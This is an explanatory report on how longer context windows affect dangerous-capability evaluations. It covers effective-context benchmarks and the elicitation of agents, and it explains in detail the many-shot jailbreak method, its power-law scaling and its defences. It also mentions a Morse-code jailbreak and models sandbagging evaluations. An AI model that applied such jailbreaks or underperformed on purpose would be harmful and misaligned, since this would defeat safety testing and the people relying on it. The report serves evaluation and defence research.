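# How growing context windows changed which dangerous capabilities are worth evaluating

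## What are a context window and a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model can take into account in a single call. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a pathogen. A danger is worth testing for only if a model could plausibly bring it about, and that depends partly on how much text the model can work with. Between early 2023 and late 2026, the context windows of leading models grew from a few thousand tokens to a million or more. This report examines which dangers that growth made worth testing for, and how much of the change was due to something else.

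### Tokens and the window

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average slightly shorter than an English word. The AI research group Epoch AI counts about 100,000 tokens in the 75,000 words of the first Harry Potter novel, so a million-token context window holds about ten copies of the book. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. Almost everything in a call to the model takes up room in the window, including standing instructions, earlier messages, documents, images, descriptions of available tools, the reply, and any reasoning the model writes before it replies. If the input alone is too long, the service returns an error. A chat feels continuous only because the software resends the earlier conversation with every new message.

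Text in the window can also change what a model can do. A model given a few sentences in an invented notation, with their translations, will often translate the next one correctly, even though its weights (the numbers that training sets) don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each worked example in the prompt is called a shot. *Context Engineering*, a technical primer, traces the set-up to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. Longer windows hold more examples. Epoch AI suggests that very long ones could hold months of work experience. Current models still fall short of that, since a million tokens records only about half an hour of activity on a computer screen, at 250 tokens an image and two images a second.

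Long windows at first required a lot of computation because of attention, the operation that relates the tokens of an input to one another. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* notes that *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, so going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the number of pairs from a million to a trillion. Long sequences are also less common than short ones in training data, so models get less training in connecting distant passages. One technique, position interpolation, rescales the signals that mark each token's place so that a model trained on short inputs can accept longer ones, though it becomes somewhat less precise about token positions. Further training on long tasks has also made models better at using the information in their inputs.

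Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Prices for long inputs have since fallen. *Understanding the context window*, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, describes a million-token window as a trial feature, with requests over 200,000 tokens charged at double the usual rate for input and 1.5 times the usual rate for output. By late 2026, the million-token window was the default on Anthropic's newest models at the ordinary rate, except on the small Haiku 5.5, where prompts above 100,000 tokens cost more. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have dropped the surcharge if long inputs were still as expensive to process.

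### The agent loop and the three quantities

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task is done. Software called a scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model answers with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the command and its result to the context, and calls the model again, so the context grows with each turn.

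Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. The hundredth call would then have to read 203,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token window can hold. All hundred calls together would read 10.4 million tokens, because each call rereads all the earlier tokens. In general, with *s* tokens of instructions and *a* tokens added per step, *n* calls read *ns* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The context grows linearly with the number of steps, while the total number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

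The context window, the current context length and the total token budget are different quantities. The window is the model's limit on context length, and the current context length is how much of that limit one call uses. The total token budget is the number of tokens the model may read and write over a whole run, and the window does not limit it. For example, an agent that makes 1,000 calls of 100,000 tokens each uses 100 million tokens, as much text as a thousand novels, but a 200,000-token window is enough because no call exceeds 100,000 tokens. Most of those tokens are repeats. Providers can store the computation for a repeated opening and charge less for it, but those tokens still take up the same space in the window.

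An agent that makes 1,000 calls has to remove text along the way to avoid overflowing its context window. The usual method is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose a detail that only later proves important. An agent attacking a network, for example, might lose a password that it saw at step 12 and needs at step 600.

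A scaffold can also clear out old tool results, or the agent can write notes to a file and reread them. The agent can hand part of the work to sub-agents with fresh contexts, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of one or two thousand. These methods let a run use more tokens in total without a larger window, so a longer run is not by itself evidence of a longer window.

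### Threat models, capability and propensity

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the testing of dangerous models into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. An alignment evaluation, which many researchers now call a propensity evaluation, measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a capability evaluation might tell an agent to break into a practice server, while a propensity evaluation might tell it to fix a bug and check whether it breaks into a server that is in the way.

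CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. Shevlane and colleagues proposed the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. They also expected propensity to be harder to establish than capability. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

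Neither kind of test is very informative without a threat model, which specifies who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint that was keeping a particular actor from causing a particular harm. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. These results are compatible because writing a protocol is a separate step from the bench work, which requires materials and practical skill. Determining which result bears on a given risk requires a threat model.

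The threat model also determines how much context and budget matter. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, wrote an example protocol for evaluating agents that could carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without being limited by how much people can do. The model need not escape or form its own goals, because someone could steal the weights and direct it to do harm. The protocol excludes models that only advise an attacker. A short set of questions can reveal a good deal about a model's advice, but a test of autonomous action has to let the agent act, often for hours, so the context window and token budget can determine the result.

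### When a failure counts as evidence

If a model succeeds at a task, it can do at least that much, unless it had memorised the answer or got lucky. A failure is harder to interpret because the weakness may lie in the model or in the test, so it is evidence of safety only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, makes the same point about published results, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities is really about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those capabilities.

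Elicitation means giving the model that chance through better prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

METR (2024) published guidelines for deciding which failures should count against a model. Spurious failures have an easy general fix, and the evaluator should either fix them or count the run as a success. For example, the token limit may have been set too low by mistake, or the agent may have submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. Real failures have no obvious fix, and they count against the model if good-faith efforts to remove them fail. METR also recognised tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task may hurt performance on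 another. For example, a summary can be so short that it omits something vital, or so long that it fills the context. METR described these guidelines as informed guesswork and had not checked experimentally that failures fall into these groups.

One of METR's examples of a real failure is that an agent on a long task may be unable to compress its current state and what it has learned enough to fit the context length. That was a fair description in March 2024, but a larger window can remove this obstacle without improving the model's reasoning. A negative result that depended on it would soon have been out of date.

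A model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, so *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and resistance to misuse separately. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a little further training can probably remove them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) identifies sandbagging as a weakness in any argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, since such arguments assume that the model did its best.

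To give a model a fair chance, an evaluation also has to match what the actor in the threat model could do. Under METR's protocol, the computing budget should be at least twice what human labour on the task would cost, or at least $1,600 for an eight-hour job at an assumed $100 an hour. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, lists extra tools and more computing at the time of use among the changes that can require a developer to update its risk report. The code also requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

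Even a careful test leaves doubt about what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, a flaw found only after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule the capability out.

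### What is worth evaluating

Long agentic tests are expensive to build and run, so nobody can run all of them on every model. One workable criterion is to evaluate a capability if a current or upcoming model might have it at a cost some actor would pay, the result would change a decision, and no cheaper test already settles the question.

Context and budgets enter the criterion most directly through the condition about cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the same kind of actor could not already cause the harm at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the run of 100 million tokens costs $100, which a petty criminal can afford. At $100 per million it costs $10,000, and the plausible attackers are fewer and better organised. The criterion includes "coming" models because good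 tests take time to build, and a test that is ready only after the capability arrives is late for the decisions it should inform.

Those decisions need to be made in advance. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework calls for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release, so the finding had consequences even though it did not prove that Astra had the capability.

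OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers and keeps slower work, such as expert attacks and laboratory studies, for cases that need more evidence. If a model cannot exploit one known flaw in a small program with hints and many attempts, testing it for a week on a simulated corporate network will probably add little. Failure on the small test is weaker evidence when the test leaves out something the real task would supply, such as the rest of the code or the record of a long intrusion. A larger context window can therefore make the slower tests necessary in cases where a small test used to be enough.

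## How much text can models take in, and how much of it do they use?

In mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had context windows of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Less than two years later, Meta advertised a model with a window of 10 million. A model's effective context is the input length up to which it still does a given task at a stated accuracy. Effective context has grown too, but it often falls far short of the advertised window and varies widely with the task.

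### The growth of the window

Epoch AI has compiled the release dates and windows of about a hundred models. With one addition from the developer Simon Willison, who tracks long-context releases on his blog, the main steps were these:

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,000 (16,000 in a longer version) |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,000 (32,000 in a longer version) |
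| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (limited preview) | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |

Google's *What is a long context window?* says the Gemini team first planned for a context window of 128,000 tokens, until one member proposed a million as a more ambitious target.

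Using data up to 5 June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. If that rate had continued from Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens, the longest window would have reached nearly 3 billion by December 2026. Instead, the leading developers have settled at about a million. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for all four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with a maximum input of 922,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can write more than a million tokens in one answer, but Yang (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *Google Gemini 4 Argon goes live*, that the input, reasoning and answer share a million-token window. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists the same window for the middle model of that family, which Google released in November 2026.

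At current list prices, filling the context window once costs about $4 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $8 with Fable 5.2. A 900,000-token prompt costs about $18 with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doubles the input rate above 272,000 tokens. Almost any attacker could afford one such call, but not necessarily many.

### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models use all the text in their windows. For each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, the researchers built an input of 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain it. The researchers then moved the passage with the answer from the first position towards the last and left everything else unchanged. A model that used its whole input equally well would have scored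 the same wherever the passage was.

Given 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Given only the passage containing the answer, it answered 88.3% correctly.

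These inputs averaged about 2,900 tokens, so the problem appeared well within a 4,000-token window. Liu and colleagues also tested the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 16,000-token window. On the same 20 passages, it scored within half a point of the 4,000-token version at every position, so quadrupling the window had not made the model better at using text that already fit.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude 1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% at every position. A simpler test asked for the value paired with a random key in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 did almost perfectly on it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst on pairs in the middle of the list.

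Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) offer an explanation for the U-shape in a later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle*. They trained small models from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Tasks that mostly required recent items produced the advantage for the end of the input, while tasks that required recall of the whole list produced the advantage for the beginning. The advantage for the beginning was also helped by the way models process text from left to right and by attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. If this is right, the U-shape reflects the kinds of recall the training data requires, and different training could flatten it.

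Retests suggest that the curve has changed. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models still did best with text near the end, but in long inputs they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding a sentence planted at 11 different positions, and found that position had no notable effect. At least for simple retrieval, the position problem of 2023 has mostly gone away.

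### Why one planted sentence is too easy

The planted-sentence task, usually called needle in a haystack, dates from November 2023. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes how Greg Kamradt inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long document, then asked what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 both did worse as the document grew, especially when the sentence was near the middle. By March 2024, Claude 3 did much better, and Google Cloud's *Long context* now gives Gemini's retrieval accuracy as above 99%.

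Some of the early failure came from the prompt. Willison notes that Anthropic raised Claude 2.1's score on its own version of the test from 27% to 98% by adding one line at the end of the prompt. The line began the model's answer by saying that the most relevant sentence would follow. The model could evidently find the sentence all along, so an evaluator who had stopped at 27% would have badly underestimated it.

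The task is easy because the question repeats words from the planted sentence and nothing else in the document looks like an answer, so the model only has to match a few words once. A team at Adobe removed the shared wording. For example, the planted sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model must connect the opera house to Dresden, which leading models usually do correctly when the prompt is short. Lee reports that at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 99% to 70% for GPT-4o, from 88% to 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 82% to 22% for Llama 4 Scout. Accuracy dropped further when the question asked about Saxony, which added a second inference step.

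Chroma points out that most of the Adobe questions require outside knowledge, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording. To do that, Chroma wrote eight versions of the same answer, some worded much like the question and others less so, and hid each in inputs of eight lengths. The models could handle even the distant wordings in short inputs, but as the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on those than on the closer wordings. Adding one wrong sentence that resembled the answer lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it more. Claude models tended to abstain when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

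Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and Chroma has no firm explanation. Chroma sells retrieval software, an alternative to putting everything in the context window, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that long inputs degrade performance. But its experiments hold the question fixed and vary only the input's length, which makes the basic result fairly convincing.

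Other tests require a model to use several parts of the input. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* describes RULER, whose 13 tasks include following a chain of references between passages and aggregating information from across the text. It also describes OpenAI's MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the second. Chroma's closest equivalent used 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens. Some questions required the model to combine information from several conversations or work out the time between two events. Every model did better when it received only the relevant tokens, about 300 of them. Letting the models reason first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

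Noticing that something is missing is even harder. In AbsenceBench, a model gets a document and a copy with parts removed, and has to list the removed parts. Willison reproduces results from June 2025, in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2% overall but only 30.9% on changes to computer code. Spotting that a programmer has left out a permission check is a similar problem.

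Developers have sometimes published little about how well their long context windows work. Mai and Attia chose ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens for their public leaderboard. They found no earlier long-context results from Amazon for one of these, Nova Premier, which has a million-token window. To include every model, they limited their own tests to 128,000 tokens, just over 1% of the longest window on the list.

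### The length at which accuracy is still 80%

Epoch AI measures a model's effective context as the input length at which it still gets 80% of answers right, combined over two long-context benchmarks. In mid-2025, some models had an effective context much shorter than their window. Llama 4 Scout had a window of 10 million tokens but an effective context of 464. The June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of 1 million and an effective context of about 877,000. OpenAI's o3 had a window of 200,000 and an effective context of about 126,000, which was roughly fifty times that of GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1's window was five times larger.

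The measure improved faster than context windows grew. Epoch AI reported a gain of over 250-fold among top models in nine months. The record in its table rose 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, so the 250-fold figure presumably describes a trend across several models.

Individual entries in the table need some caution. Llama 4 Scout's value of 464 tokens is less than a page of text, and probably means that the model missed the 80% mark even on the shortest inputs. If so, much of its difficulty came from the questions rather than the length. The table also has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same March 2025 date in their names, one at 122,505 tokens and the other at 13,643. Settings also affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from 18,442 to 141,892 tokens in an entry labelled "8k", which seems to refer to a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens.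 Three Claude models show a four- to fivefold gain with the same label. An evaluator who switches off reasoning to save money may therefore measure a much shorter effective context than an attacker would get.

### When tool results fill the context

All of these tests give the model a finished text. An agent instead builds its own context by choosing what to read, and one poor choice can affect everything that follows. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this with 15 adapted office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program enlarges the environment by adding courses, emails and distracting announcements. The researchers measure the environment's size by the number of tokens in all the tool results an agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model made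 75 attempts at each size, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final files or records were entirely correct.

| Model (context window) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
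| DeepSeek V3.2 (130K) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (260K) | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Window size explains only part of the decline in scores. At 256,000 tokens, the environment was too large for Claude's window, so the software cut off the oldest text. Every environment fit easily in Gemini 3 Flash's window, but its score still fell from 64.0% to 17.3%. It also scored below Claude at every size up to 128,000 tokens, even though its window was five times as large.

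A larger environment often means more items to process as well as a longer context, and one mistake fails the whole attempt. An agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would get through 10 items without error about 90% of the time, but through 100 items only about 37% of the time. Some of the drop in LOCA-bench scores may come from these accumulated errors, which would occur even if the model used all of its context equally well.

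The transcripts do contain failures that look like effects of length. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. One agent searching a shop's catalogue fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and concluded that none existed. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also broke explicit formatting instructions more often, a problem that matters for safety rules as well.

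Managing the context better recovered some of the lost accuracy. The most reliable method let the model write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result, so the intermediate output never entered the context window. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own. With 75 attempts per setting, any one of these gains could be partly due to chance, but all four models that tried the method improved. Compaction helped much less. It let DeepSeek continue for an average of almost 1.5 million tokens, over ten times its window, but raised its accuracy only to 13.3%.

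Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLongBench*, looked more closely at which kinds of context cause trouble. They simulated the logs of an agent trying to guess a hidden Pokémon, then asked models questions about the logs. The agent calls a search tool, makes a guess and learns which attributes match. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Some contain hundreds of short turns, while others of the same total length contain fewer turns with very long tool results.

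Models have the most trouble with dense tool results. In logs of 128,000 tokens with long tool results, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of questions about the game's feedback but only 25.3% of questions about the tool results themselves. In logs of the same length with many short turns, the figures were 47.3% and 36.0%. Fang and colleagues link this to the amount of text a model must search to gather the evidence for one answer. That amount averaged 536 tokens in the easiest of the four conditions and 11,440 in the hardest, and accuracy fell with each increase. Four averages can't prove the link, but they show that inputs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Port scans, server logs and file listings are dense in this way, so an agent attacking a network would face the harder kind of context.

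Familiar content made the questions easier. In one task, the model had to combine all the clues in a log to name the hidden item. GPT-4.1 got roughly 30–40% of these right in the shorter logs. When the researchers replaced the Pokémon names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model's score dropped to almost zero. The models had apparently been relying on what they already knew about Pokémon. A model might similarly do better on well-known public software than on a company's private code of the same length.

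Fang and colleagues also attached four retrieval and memory systems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and at most lengths the model did better without them. Every clue matters in this game, and a summary or a search can leave one out. In LOCA-bench, a tool for saving notes helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and slightly hurt DeepSeek. Memory aids seem to help when the model is good enough to decide what to save.

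### What this means for evaluators

Several early failures have shrunk or disappeared. Finding one planted sentence is close to solved, and its position matters much less than in 2023. Users also notice trouble at greater lengths than before. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, said in January 2025 that every model seemed confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, as quoted by Willison. By June 2025, a commenter on the forum Hacker News said that Gemini 2.5 began to decline at around 100,000 tokens. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work. Harder failures, such as stopping a search too early or losing track of many small facts, were still common in LOCA-bench and AgentLongBench, but both tested models from 2025, most of which developers have since replaced.

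An evaluator therefore can't infer what a model can do from the size of its context window. Llama 4 Scout's 10-million-token window was no evidence that it could search a codebase of that length for security flaws, and o3's much smaller window didn't rule out serious work on long inputs. Evaluators have to measure effective context on material like that in the threat model, with the reasoning allowance and context management that a capable attacker would use. A model's score on finding a planted sentence is very weak evidence of whether an agent can combine a password from one log with an address from another.

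A measured weakness on long inputs can also disappear quickly. Between the April and June 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 80% length rose from 13,643 to 876,930 tokens, though the advertised window did not change. Even if some of that jump was noise, a safety case that relied on the model losing track of its input after 14,000 tokens could have gone out of date in two months. Developers who rely on such a weakness would need to repeat the long-input tests on every new version, including seemingly minor updates.

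## What can a long prompt teach a model that its training did not?

In-context learning, or learning from the prompt alone, can change a model's behaviour in two ways that matter for safety. Many examples of an assistant answering harmful requests can make a model willing to answer one it would normally refuse. Documents in the prompt can also supply knowledge missing from the model's training data. Longer context windows leave room for more examples and documents, so tests that use only short prompts can miss both effects.

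### Hundreds of examples of compliance

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied a jailbreak that relies on in-context learning. They used a model without refusal training to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, and arranged these as a fabricated conversation between a user and an assistant. They added the question they wanted answered at the end and gave the whole conversation to the target model as a single prompt.

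"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested its attack on three kinds of prompt: requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The rate of harmful answers to the requests for help was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

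An evaluator who stopped at five examples would have concluded that Claude 2.0's refusals were robust. If the longest prompts held 256 examples, each example took up about 270 tokens, so a 4,000-token window would have fit only about 15. The attack became practical for these requests because context windows grew.

### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. A value of 0 means the answer is certain, and higher values mean it is less likely. After *n* examples, the average value followed a power law:

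NLL(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly additional examples make the harmful answer more likely, and *K* is the value's floor, however many examples the prompt contains. Suppose *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. The value is then 4 after 4 examples, 1 after 64 and 0.5 after 256. For a single answer, the corresponding probabilities are about 2%, 37% and 61%. The table compares two ways of making this imaginary model safer.

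| Examples | Original model | *C* doubled to 16 | *α* halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |

If *C* doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same effect, for instance 256 instead of 64 to reach a value of 1. If *α* is halved instead, reaching 1 takes 4,096 examples. When *K* is 0, the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. *C* determines the line's height (the intercept), and *α* determines its slope.

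Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not flatten the slope. The researchers then trained models specifically to give harmless responses to prompts with up to ten bad examples, and tested them on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, and the slope barely changed. Such training might be enough if the window is short. But in the illustration above, a sixteenfold increase in *C* multiplies the number of examples needed by only 256. A million-token window is 250 times as long as a 4,000-token one, so the growth of the longest windows between early 2023 and early 2024 would almost cancel the improvement.

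The slope may be hard to change because it seems to reflect a useful ability to learn from examples. Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, also followed power laws, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally learned faster from both harmful and harmless examples. A defence that stopped models from learning from harmful examples might also make them worse at learning from useful ones.

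Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked how two small open models internally represented the same harmful question as the number of preceding examples rose from 1 to 16. The representation moved steadily from the region associated with harmful requests to the region associated with harmless ones. They argue that the examples temporarily shift the model's processing in the direction that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) would, without changing the stored weights. The argument relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it doesn't prove that prompting and fine-tuning are equivalent. If the argument is roughly right, someone who can only send prompts can still change the model's behavior in some of the ways that retraining could.

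The power law is also useful to evaluators. Suppose that ten more examples raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A hundred sampled answers would almost certainly show no difference, but the negative log-likelihood would fall from 13.8 to 9.2. An evaluator could fit the curve on short prompts and estimate the length at which the attack would start to work. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which Google's models did not provide at the time, so Anil and colleagues left those models out. The forecast could also be badly wrong if *K* is large, because the curve would flatten at lengths beyond those tested.

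### Defences and newer models

A shorter context window would prevent the attack, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model, including one technique that reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The paper gives the same figures for a warning text added before and after a prompt with 205 examples on the topic of deception. It does not measure how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate use. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the success rate only to 54%.

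The placement of those refusals may have been the problem. Chen and colleagues found that adding a single example of a refusal after the harmful question cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing the same example at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 58.0%. Defences that rely on instructions in the prompt can also weaken as the prompt gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that in long contexts, safety instructions did worse than no instructions, while defences applied to the model's internal activations remained effective.

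In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) greatly flattened the slope, and often eliminated it, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained between 8 and 65 bad examples followed by a proper response. They also tried removing from the user's text any markers that separate user and assistant turns, and combining the two defences worked best. With 48 examples, the fine-tuned model gave almost no harmful answers, and it refused fewer harmless requests than it had before fine-tuning. The result may be better than in the 2024 experiments because the model was trained on longer attacks.

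However, the experiment used prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. Some slope remained on one dataset, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would start working there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is about 3% of a million-token window. Their result shows that training can change the slope, but a developer would have to repeat the test at much greater lengths before relying on it.

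More capable models have become harder to jailbreak with many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues report success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because their table lists 32 examples for all four models, while their text gives 64 and 256 for the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples. On GPT-4o, a gradually escalating conversation succeeded on 46% of the same harmful requests, so an evaluator who tested only many-shot prompts would have greatly underestimated how easily it could be jailbroken.

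Results from 2026 are consistent with this, though less direct. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models. Fixed templates, including some with a few examples, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. When another model explored and refined many versions of the prompt, attacks succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. Franco did not test prompts with hundreds of examples, so these results do not show how success changes with the number of examples on current models. Robustness in one version is also weak evidence about the next, since Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 on the attacks that both faced, though a different attacking model may account for part of the gap.

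### Learning a language from a grammar book

Examples of compliance mostly unlock abilities that a model already has. Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) tests whether a prompt can teach a new one. It asks models to translate between English and Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no text online. The models work mainly from a 500-page grammar, along with a word list and several hundred translated sentences. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with this material in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

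The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the person wasn't fluent, may have learned from the test sentences, and rated the translations, including their own. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction.

Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book helped. They divided it into translated examples and grammatical explanations, then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one part or both. They scored the results with chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's characters and words match a reference.

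| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
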